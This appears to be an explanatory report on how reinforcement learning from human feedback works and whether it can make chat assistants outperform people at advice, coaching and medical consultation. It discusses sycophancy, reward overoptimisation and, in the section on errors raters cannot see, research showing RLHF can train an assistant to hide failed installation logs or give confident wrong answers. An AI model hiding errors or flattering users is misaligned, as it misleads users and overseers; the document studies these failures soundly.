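# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the interpersonal skill of chat assistants

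## How preference training works and what counts as outperforming people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of which reply to a message is better. A second model learns to predict those judgements and gives any reply a score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. OpenAI trained the original ChatGPT this way in 2022, and the method is now one part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text.

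Many people bring chat assistants problems they would otherwise take to a friend, coach, doctor or therapist. Whether training on human judgements can make an assistant better than people at these conversations depends on what the training rewards, and on what "better" and "people" mean. The judgements come largely from paid contractors who compare texts on a screen. The contractors only have to recognise a good reply, which is easier than writing one, so the training may work even though this seems a poor way to teach bedside manner.

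### From predicting text to answering a message

A language model first learns from a huge body of writing, mostly from the web, how probable each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking one token after another. At this stage developers call it a base model, and it only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and scraps of web-page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, the same Llama model with post-training added, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

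Suppose a user writes, "I had a horrible fight with my sister at Mum's birthday and she won't answer my texts. What should I do?" A base model might well continue this as if it were the opening of a forum post, adding a stranger's comment or another paragraph about the party.

The first step of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, fixes that. Developers collect example dialogues, each pairing a message with a good reply, and continue the next-token training on them, counting only errors in the reply. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template for later work. They hired about 40 contractors using a screening test and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. After this step, a model answers the message about the sister, roughly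 in the manner of whoever wrote the examples. But the examples don't show which of two decent replies is better.

### Turning comparisons into a score

That information comes from comparisons. The fine-tuned model drafts several replies to the same message, and a person judges which are better. Suppose it drafts two replies about the quarrel. A "siding" reply takes the user's side, saying that the sister behaved badly, that the hurt is understandable, and that it is fair to wait until she apologises. A "bridging" reply is also sympathetic, but it asks what might have upset the sister and offers a two-line text to send her tonight.

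InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Any two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the labellers had not written the prompts and could misread what the user intended.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic instead had crowdworkers hold their own open-ended conversations with the model and pick the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and they updated the models roughly weekly on fresh judgements. Each crowdworker therefore judged replies to their own messages. Lambert lists whether the same person should write the message and grade the reply as an open question, because of the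 risk of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

The records of all these choices are the preference data, and the reward model learns from them. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered at the output end so that it returns a single number for a message and a reply. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices:

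P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, each reply has an even chance of being chosen. If reply A scores 1 point higher, its chance is about 73%. A gap of 2 raises that to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The error on each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. With a gap of 1, that error is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring reply and 1.31 if the labeller chose the other.

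If 73 of every 100 labellers prefer the siding reply, the fitted gap is 1, whether the majority cared a great deal or hardly at all, and whether the other 27 found the reply a bit dull or thought it would split the family. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons may hide how intense a preference is. This matters little for a question about formatting a table, but it matters more for advice to someone in distress, because an occasional reply that does real damage may outweigh many small gains in pleasantness.

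### The reinforcement learning step

Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes replies to a large set of messages, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. InstructGPT went through about 31,000 prompts at this step, with no further human labels. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

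maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The message is x and the reply is y. The model under training is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The first term is the average score of the replies that π writes. The second is the KL penalty, which keeps those replies statistically close to what the starting model would have written, and β sets its strength. To calculate KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), one takes replies that π writes, divides each reply's probability under π by its probability under π₀, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. If training has made a reply eight times as probable, the logarithm is about 2.1, and with β set at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.21 points from that reply's reward.

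Developers accept that tradeoff because the reward model only approximates people's judgments. Optimising too strongly for its score leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality people wanted falls.

A smaller β makes the model favor higher-scoring replies more strongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a formula for the model that best satisfies the objective, in which each reply's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the fine-tuned starting model writes the bridging reply three times as often as the siding reply, and the siding reply scores 1 point higher. With β at 1, the two end up about equally common. With β at 0.5, the siding reply leads by roughly five to two. With β at 0.1, it leads by more than 7,000 to one. Real training runs don't reach this optimum, but they tend in the same direction, so a preference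 that 27% of the judges did not share can become something the assistant does nearly every time. Under this formula, a reply that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

The score also covers only one reply. In the standard arrangement, as Lambert explains, the message comes from a dataset, the model replies, and the episode ends, so the reply has no influence on the next message. The score doesn't reflect what the user would have written back or what the sister did afterwards. Some developers train on longer exchanges, but the basic method optimises single replies, whereas a coach or a doctor works over a whole conversation and often over many.

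The effect of RLHF is easiest to see in tone. Lambert gives two possible answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other calls the stress a normal reaction and suggests one quick run-through, choosing the one or two points that matter most, and then resting. The practical advice is nearly the same. In his account, supervised fine-tuning gives a model the question-and-answer form, and RLHF supplies the warmth. He doesn't think this makes RLHF merely superficial, because how someone presents information affects what the other person takes from it. That seems right at least for coaching and support, where manner is a good part of the job.

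### Direct preference optimisation, AI judges and rubrics

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, one of several variants of this approach, which needs no separate reward model. The best possible model under the objective above has a known formula, which can be rearranged to express a reply's reward in terms of probabilities. The reward is β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the message and cancels out when two replies are compared. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula lets training work directly on the recorded pairs, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the starting model and the rejected reply less so. The paper claimed results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms. Lambert, with three more years of evidence, finds that methods with a true reinforcement learning step still perform better, despite their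 complexity. Strictly speaking, DPO is not RLHF, because no learned model scores the replies. But it learns from the same preference data under the same assumption about choices, so experiments with DPO are still relevant to what human judgements can teach an assistant.

In a second variant, called AI feedback, a language model compares the replies instead of people, and training then proceeds as before. The idea goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a model criticised and revised its own replies using a written list of principles, and a model then chose between pairs of replies by the same principles. The AI judgements covered only harmlessness, and the researchers still used human comparisons for helpfulness. AI feedback is attractive largely because it is cheap. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one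 from an AI judge costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. Twenty contractors would disagree about the quarrel with the sister, while an AI judge would give far more consistent answers, even when they were wrong.

Rubric rewards score a reply against a checklist instead of by overall impression. Somebody writes criteria for a good reply to a given message, a language model checks the reply against each one, and the weighted result becomes the training score. Experts may write the criteria, but in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) a language model drafts them from a reference answer and labels each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. For the quarrel, an essential criterion might be that the reply addresses any hint of violence, an important one that it leaves room for the sister's account,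 and a pitfall that it declares who was right after hearing one side. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer. Most interpersonal tasks are of this kind. Rubrics can bring a therapist's or a doctor's standards into the training if someone can write them down.

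### What current assistants combine, and how much of it is public

Developers train today's assistants with most of these methods together, and repeat them many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models. The most detailed accounts come from developers who publish their models' weights, and Lambert's book (September 2026 edition) summarises several of them. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 on about a million example dialogues and about a million preference pairs, and then used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with answers that a program can verify. DeepSeek R1 (2025) was trained mainly on reasoning problems, with a final round that combined verifiable answers with preference-based reward models for general requests. In 2026 several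 developers have begun training a set of specialist models and merging their skills into one final model. Kimi K3 uses nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten, while GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before a similar merger.

The companies behind the most popular assistants disclose less. Anthropic has kept using Constitutional AI and has revised its list of principles. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and has trained reasoning models such as o1 to refer to its written safety policies. NVIDIA reports using a mix of human preference data and AI feedback for its Nemotron models. Lambert ranks the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the training process and says that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preferences in the latest models.

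This limits what one can conclude from almost any comparison between an assistant and a person. A trial that compares ChatGPT with a doctor tests the combined effect of pretraining, example dialogues, human and AI preferences, perhaps rubrics, and any instructions the researchers put before the conversation. If the assistant does well, RLHF may or may not be the reason. Finding out requires training the same model with and without the preference step and comparing the two. Some well-known coaching and therapy programs follow a script or were trained on written dialogues without a preference step, so their successes and failures are not evidence about RLHF.

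### Which people, and under what conditions

In this report, an interpersonal task is one where success depends on both getting the facts right and handling another person's situation and feelings well. Such tasks include coaching, personal advice, emotional support and medical consultation. For example, a consultation fails if the doctor makes the correct diagnosis but frightens the patient out of treatment.

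"Better than people" can refer to at least three groups. The average person has no training in the task, such as a crowdworker recruited online to write replies to strangers. A practitioner does the task for a living, as a doctor, therapist or accredited coach does. A skilled practitioner is one whom researchers have selected for experience or measured ability and who works under normal conditions. For the quarrel, these would be a stranger with common sense, a family therapist, and a family therapist with a good record and a full session to spend on it. A close friend, who has no training but may have known the sister for twenty years, doesn't fit well into any of these groups.

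Working conditions alone can decide a comparison between people and a chatbot. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) examines data from a study comparing physicians' answers on a Reddit forum with ChatGPT's. The physicians' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. One doctor told a person who feared cancer that it didn't sound like cancer and advised them to stop googling. These were real practitioners, but two lines on a forum don't show what a good doctor does with a patient in the room. Collins draws a different conclusion, which is also fair. When people discuss whether AI should take over a task, they tend to picture an ideal physician with excellent bedside manner, which most patients don't have. Outperforming curt forum replies is useful to someone whose only alternative is the forum, but it doesn't show how the assistant would compare with a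 skilled practitioner.

### Four measures of success

Studies also differ in what they count as doing well. The easiest measure is whether the user likes the reply. A study may instead use expert ratings, which apply professional standards but still assess only the text. It may measure whether the person acts differently afterwards, such as by making the appointment, sending the message or keeping to the plan. Or it may measure whether the person ends up better off in health, mood, work or whatever they came about. Measuring behaviour or outcomes costs more and takes longer, but these are the results people usually want from a coach or a doctor.

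Preference training is close to the first of these, but it rewards what a labeller likes, and the labeller is often guessing on the user's behalf. Rubric rewards can bring the training closer to expert ratings. In the basic pipeline, no score depends on what the user did next or how things turned out, and labellers can't easily predict either. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their labellers to mark potentially harmful outputs, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would end up using the text.

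In the hypothetical quarrel, these measures can give different results. The user reads the siding reply, feels understood, and presses the thumbs-up button. The friend who said "oh, just ring her" seems careless by comparison, so by the user's rating the assistant has outperformed the average person. A family therapist might rate the same reply lower for judging the sister after hearing only one side. The user follows the advice and waits for an apology, but the sister is waiting for one too, and five months later they are still not speaking. The user wanted to reconcile and is now worse off than if they had followed the friend's suggestion, but the assistant's record of the exchange still shows only the thumbs-up. Just as easily, a bridging reply could annoy the user that night and lead to a phone call by the weekend.

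## Why learning from human judgements can exceed the average person, and where it stops

People who couldn't write good advice may still be able to train an assistant to give it, because the assistant starts with knowledge that they lack. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model it later turned into InstructGPT, on more medical writing than a layperson sees in a lifetime. The training text also included many forum posts, so GPT-3 might answer a question about a persistent cough the way a stranger on the internet would. Its best answer may well have been better than what most people get by asking on Reddit, but it gave that answer only some of the time. The task for RLHF is to get a model to give its best health advice, using raters who have less medical knowledge than the model has.

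Fine-tuning on written examples doesn't achieve this, since a model that imitates laypeople's advice gives advice like theirs. In OpenAI's 2020 experiment on summarising Reddit posts, reinforcement learning on human comparisons let a model write better summaries than human writers, whereas imitation would at best have matched them. Reinforcement learning may not be necessary, since a developer could instead fine-tune a model to predict each piece of advice together with a rating, and then ask it for advice with a high rating. But that also depends on somebody's judgement of which advice is good.

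### How a model can outgrow its raters

Judging a reply is easier than writing one, but how much easier depends on the task. Someone who would never have thought of drafting a text to an estranged sister can see, when they read the draft, that it is a better idea than waiting. Most people can also tell a kind reply from a cold one. The advantage is much smaller for the content of medical advice, because a layperson who doesn't know the right dose of a drug won't spot a wrong one.

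Raters also make different mistakes, and some cancel out. Suppose one rater's opinion of a reply has a correlation of 0.3 with how much the reply really helps. If the raters' errors are independent, the average opinion of ten raters has a correlation of about 0.71. Developers rarely pay ten people to judge the same pair, but a reward model does something similar when it fits one scoring rule to thousands of single judgements. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that with unlimited data the reward model ranks replies by their average benefit if the noise is independent from reply to reply and follows the same well-behaved distribution for every reply.

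Averaging doesn't cancel errors that raters share. If half of the error variance comes from an error that every rater makes, such as mistaking confidence for competence, the average of ten raters reaches a correlation of only 0.39, and adding more raters can't raise it above 0.41.

A capable model can sometimes correct its teacher's mistakes using what it already knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small language models standing in for the human raters. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success was:

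gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. On 22 standard language tasks, including ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%.

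The result was much weaker on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues didn't run the reinforcement learning step, and a small model's errors differ from a person's, so the 10% figure can't be assumed to hold for human raters. Still, it suggests that a model may correct poor labels about the sentiment of a film review but copy most of its teacher's poor judgement about which reply is better.

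### The best of 16 replies

Selection is the easiest part of the argument to quantify. In best-of-n sampling, a model drafts several replies to one message, say 16, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward score. This doesn't change the model, but like reinforcement learning, it shifts the output towards high-scoring replies.

If the scores and true benefit of a model's replies are both normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 16 independent replies has an expected score 1.77 standard deviations above the model's average. The expected gain in true benefit, also in standard deviations, is 1.77 times the correlation between score and benefit. If the correlation is 0.5, the gain is 0.88, which is about the 81st percentile of the model's own replies. If it is 0.2, the gain is 0.35, or about the 64th percentile.

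| Correlation of score with benefit | Average gain, best of 16 | Percentile of the model's replies | Average gain, best of 1,000 | Percentile of the model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.77 | 96th | 3.24 | 99.9th |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 81st | 1.62 | 95th |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 64th | 0.65 | 74th |
| −0.2 | −0.35 | 36th | −0.65 | 26th |

Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 improves the chosen reply more, on average, than drafting 1,000 replies instead of 16. Some chosen replies are still worse than the model's average reply, roughly one in six with a correlation of 0.5 and more than one in three with a correlation of 0.2.

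The calculation assumes that quality fits on one scale, that the drafts are independent, and that the score tracks benefit as closely among the very best replies as among ordinary ones. The correlation also has to hold among replies to the same message. A reward model could look accurate across a dataset because it separates easy questions from hard ones, but be poor at choosing between two replies to the same message.

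This simple picture has some experimental support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) concluded from experiments with reward models that optimising a reward behaves much like using noisy comparisons to choose among normally distributed draws.

Converting the table's percentiles into percentiles of human replies requires knowing the average and spread of people's replies on the same scale. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary people's demonstrations could plausibly bring a model to about the average person's level. If the model starts there and its replies vary as much as people's do, a gain of 0.88 puts its average reply at the 81st percentile of human replies. If it starts one standard deviation lower, the same gain takes it only to the 45th percentile. If it starts at the average person's level but its replies vary half as much as people's,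 it reaches the 67th.

Ranking replies is also different from ranking people, because the quality of each person's replies varies. Suppose that half the variance in the quality of human replies comes from differences between people and half from variation within each person. The model that reached the 81st percentile of replies would then have a better average than about 89% of people. It would still fall well short of a group of practitioners whose average lay 1.5 standard deviations above the public's. By this argument, a model can pass the average person even with quite mediocre raters, but where it ends up depends on its starting point, which can't be calculated this way.

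### When a higher score stops helping

In this example, stronger selection always helps as long as the correlation is positive. With real reward models, too much selection can make replies worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the truth and had it label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained "proxy" reward models on most of those labels and then optimised replies for the proxy scores. Since they could look up the gold score of any reply, they could track how quality changed during optimisation.

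The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve to each method:

- For best-of-n sampling, gain = d(α − βd)
- For reinforcement learning, gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, so it measures how far the replies have moved. The coefficient α sets the initial rise and β sets the strength of the later loss, and their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

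For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which for 16 drafts is 1.84, so d is about 1.35. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, values invented for illustration, 16 drafts give a gain of 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 drafts, and after that each further draft makes the chosen reply worse on average. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

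Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selection raises quality and noise in proportion to their variances. With a correlation of 0.5 between proxy and true quality, a quarter of the apparent gain is real, however strong the selection. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to replies moving outside the range of the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The same could happen with sympathy in emotional support. One sentence acknowledging that the quarrel hurts is welcome, but a reward model trained only on replies with one or two such sentences may score a reply with nine even higher.

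Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences stand in for true quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimisation in that study and may have made it worse. The effect of the assistant's size is less settled. Gao and colleagues found about the same overoptimisation in the two sizes they compared. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this with a later result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter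 model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one, and another in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more than weaker ones did.

Fresh human judgements help because they cover the kind of reply the model has recently started to write. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add βd log k to the final gain. That calculation assumes the coefficients stay the same from round to round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a more recent analysis in which retraining slowed overoptimisation, but each round brought a smaller improvement than the last.

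Aouad and colleagues' theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested the effect of the number of comparisons using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Leaving constants aside, the formula implies that 500 times as much data raises the attainable gain by about 40%. A plain logarithm, without the square root, fitted almost as well in several of their tests, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish quickly. The same pattern appeared when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, which supports the idea that independent errors cancel. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their law on human preferences.

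### Errors that raters cannot see

In these experiments the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out cases where a person chooses a reply that only appears to be what they wanted. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened.

In one example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages when it runs the installation. If the log shows nothing, the rater has to guess whether the assistant skipped the step or hid a failure. A trusting rater prefers the empty log to one with a visible error, and RLHF then trains the assistant to hide its errors.

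Advice works similarly. Suppose a user asks whether a new painkiller is safe with their other medicine. The assistant could answer yes, or it could answer that it depends on the medicine and that a pharmacist can check. Let a correct yes be worth 10 points, a wrong yes −20, and the referral 5. A rater who is 90% sure that the assistant knows the answer values the yes at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points, and picks it over the referral. Training on such choices makes the confident yes more common, including in cases where it is wrong.

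Lang and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong, comparing the model RLHF produces with the model that would actually be best. In deceptive inflation, the trained model looks better to the rater than the ideal model does, and the rater overestimates it by more than they would the ideal model. In overjustification, the trained model does worse than the ideal one because it puts effort into being seen to do well. They give the example of a doctoral student who uses all of a weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor to go through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Similarly, a medical assistant might fill its reply with twelve unlikely diagnoses to show that it has considered them.

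They prove that at least one of these faults must appear if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, the top-rated model is not truly the best, and the truly best model does not tie for the top rating. The result also holds for DPO. They assume that raters choose sensibly given their beliefs, so real raters may well do worse. Other researchers have since found behaviour like deceptive inflation in experiments with raters who were short of time.

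Collecting more judgements of the same kind doesn't help, because the missing information isn't in any of them. Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of what raters believe, several reward functions can fit every choice equally well but lead to different behaviour. In their four small test cases, ordinary RLHF failed every time, while a version that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best behaviour in three, though one of these was luck according to their own analysis.

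### Raters who want different things

Some disagreement between raters is not error. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income, mood or understanding of the instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, preference training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average share of raters who prefer it to the alternatives.

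Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is an assistant that helps school students apply to college. It could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of the raters come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20% it is worth 20. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is 3.2, but 80% of the raters prefer a reply without it, so preference training teaches the assistant to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to the strongest preferences could let a small group with extreme preferences decide.

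Emotional support follows the same pattern. Asking users whether they feel safe at home may seem intrusive to nine out of ten and matter enormously to the tenth.

Unlimited comparisons don't solve this either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no deterministic method can always rank replies by average benefit from comparisons alone. The ranking can be wrong even when the majority favours the more beneficial reply in every pair. Numerical ratings would do better in principle, because fitting a model to them by least squares gives the average benefit. In practice, one rater's 7 would have to mean the same as another's.

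A reward model can be trained to indicate where its raters were divided. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained versions that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number, using a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they used the low end of that range, one version scored a harmful reply above a safe one on 13% of prompts designed to get round safety training, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. It was about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model at predicting which reply people found more helpful. A wide range could flag advice that suits some people and harms others, so that a coaching assistant asks a question before giving it.

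*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) analyzes how much benefit users can lose. Distortion is the best average benefit any model could give users, divided by the average benefit the trained model gives them, in the worst case. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose replies do at least as well as any other model's in head-to-head comparisons, has the lowest distortion possible in the paper's framework. The distortion of standard RLHF can be exponentially worse when the model must stay close to its starting point, and it has no upper limit for some ways of choosing which replies to compare. These worst-case results don't measure how much benefit users of today's assistants lose.

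### Benefits that come weeks later

A rater usually chooses within minutes of reading a reply, but the benefit of coaching or treatment may take weeks to appear. Physiotherapy exercises may hurt before they help, and advice that eventually gets someone with a fear of driving back on the road may make them feel worse at first. Raters who judge such replies are forecasting how well they will work, and the reward model learns to predict those forecasts. One can treat this as partial observability in which raters cannot see the future, and deceptive inflation then includes promising more improvement than the user will get.

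If the forecasts are merely poor, the correlation in the table drops and selection does little. If replies that comfort people tonight tend to leave them worse off next month, the correlation is negative. At a correlation of −0.2, choosing the top-rated of 16 replies gives an average result at the 36th percentile of the model's unselected replies, and choosing the top-rated of 1,000 gives one at the 26th. Optimising harder then makes the assistant less useful while raising its ratings.

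Asking people later how things turned out would help, but it gives much less information for the money. A follow-up after six weeks yields one answer for a conversation of perhaps thirty replies, and many other things will have happened in the meantime. A developer would need a great many follow-ups to learn which kinds of reply affected the outcome.

### What better data can fix

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) catalogues the method's difficulties and distinguishes open problems from fundamental limits. For interpersonal tasks, a useful way to tell them apart is to ask whether more comparisons of the same kind would help.

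More comparisons help when raters are careless or inconsistent, or when the reward model has seen too few examples, although the returns diminish. Fresh comparisons also delay overoptimisation. Recruiting raters who resemble the users removes some bias, but it would not stop the model from leaving out the Pell Grant, which is for lower-income students, if 80% of the users really were from richer families.

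They do not help where the comparisons leave out something that matters, such as a fact the rater couldn't check, the strength of a preference, or what happened in the following month. Those cases need other information, such as a pharmacist's review, ratings of how much something matters, or a follow-up interview. Preference training can use the first two fairly easily if somebody pays for them. These limits therefore apply to comparisons by uninformed raters but not to every use of human feedback.

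### Looking good, being good, and sandwiching

Some alignment researchers think the problem goes deeper than missing information. They argue that any training signal based on human approval selects for whatever looks good to humans, and that such training is most likely to fail where something looks good but isn't. People often don't know what they want in enough detail to ask the right questions, let alone evaluate an answer. One critic compares this to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. Each lacks the other's expertise, and centuries of practice have not made the result as good as a contract written by an owner who is also a lawyer.

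Critics also object that this kind of training leaves the model a black box. If GPT-3 contained medical knowledge, they would rather find that knowledge inside it and get the model to use it than adjust the outputs until people approve of them.

Defenders of learning from human judgements agree that a model that looks good without being good is a serious danger. They answer that plain approval is only the starting point, and that researchers can look for ways to improve weak judges and measure whether these work. They propose an experiment in which laypeople who know less than the model train it, and experts who know more check the result. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

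For health advice, researchers would pick questions on which a model could do better than laypeople but doctors can still tell good answers from bad. Laypeople would then give all the feedback, with whatever help the researchers can devise. They might break a recommendation into small claims and check each one, or have the model explain its reasons. The training would use no judgements from doctors, new or old. Afterwards, doctors would assess the advice, and the researchers could compare it with advice from a model trained directly on doctors' judgements. If the laypeople's model comes close, the aids worked. If laypeople love its advice but doctors don't, the training has failed in the way the critics predict.

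Researchers can also create the weaker group by giving competent people too little time or withholding relevant facts from them. Burns and colleagues' experiment has a similar design, but uses a small model instead of laypeople and correct labels instead of experts.

The critics accept that such a check has some value, with caveats. If the researchers try too many versions, they will end up selecting for whatever gets past the experts too. A method that works under light optimisation may fail under heavy optimisation, much as the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment rose before it fell. And success with a model that can't yet represent its judges' psychology in detail might not carry over to one that can.

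Sandwiching also needs experts who agree. Doctors mostly agree on how to treat a urinary infection, so their verdict can settle whether the laypeople's training worked. If three family therapists were asked about the quarrel with the sister, one might recommend a phone call, another a letter and the third a month of silence.

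## Training experiments that improved interpersonal skill

Few experiments on interpersonal tasks change an assistant's training and measure the result, and most of those don't compare the assistant with people. The best-known comparisons between AI and people tested finished products without changing their training.

### Early comparisons with human writers

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train a model that wrote better summaries than Reddit users had written of their own posts. That is a fairly low bar, since people don't try very hard when they add a quick summary to a post. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general requests with InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's, but comparing two models doesn't show how either would compare with a person.

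Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gives high-quality, helpful and honest replies. Crowdworkers then compared these replies with those of the researchers' own model, and preferred the model's slightly more often, about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn that the result may not represent performance on real tasks, and that nobody in this test was trying to make the model fail.

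The comparison with the writers also calls for caution because the model had been trained on the judgements of crowdworkers, the same kind of people who judged its replies, and the writers presumably had no such preparation. The writers were also professional writers, not coaches or therapists, and someone can write a graceful reply about a quarrel with a sister without knowing how a family therapist would handle it.

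Bai and colleagues trained their model with reinforcement learning alone, apart from a step that resembles prompting, and did not use the written demonstrations that InstructGPT started from. Weekly rounds of fresh judgements improved how crowdworkers rated the model, and a controlled experiment with the amount of data held fixed supported this. They also looked for overoptimisation by training two reward models on separate halves of their data, optimising against one and scoring with the other. The two models' scores agreed fairly well up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores.

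"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" predicted that human feedback would help most where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. Most interpersonal tasks fit that description.

### Predicting what each person will accept

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, mediates group discussions of political questions by writing statements that people who disagree can all accept. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) explains that it combines two fine-tuned language models. One drafts candidate statements for the group. The other, a personalised reward model, uses a participant's own opinion to predict how that participant would rank the drafts.

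Suppose three neighbours are arguing about closing their street to cars. One runs a shop and worries about deliveries, one has a child who walks to school, and one uses a wheelchair and needs taxis to stop at the door. The first model drafts several statements. The second predicts how each neighbour would rank them, and the system looks for the statement the group as a whole is most likely to endorse. The neighbours then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

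An ordinary reward model trained mostly on parents' judgements might favour a full closure and fail to account for the taxis, much as the college adviser left out the Pell Grant. The personalised version avoids part of this problem because it predicts each person's reaction separately, but the outcome still depends on how the system combines the rankings.

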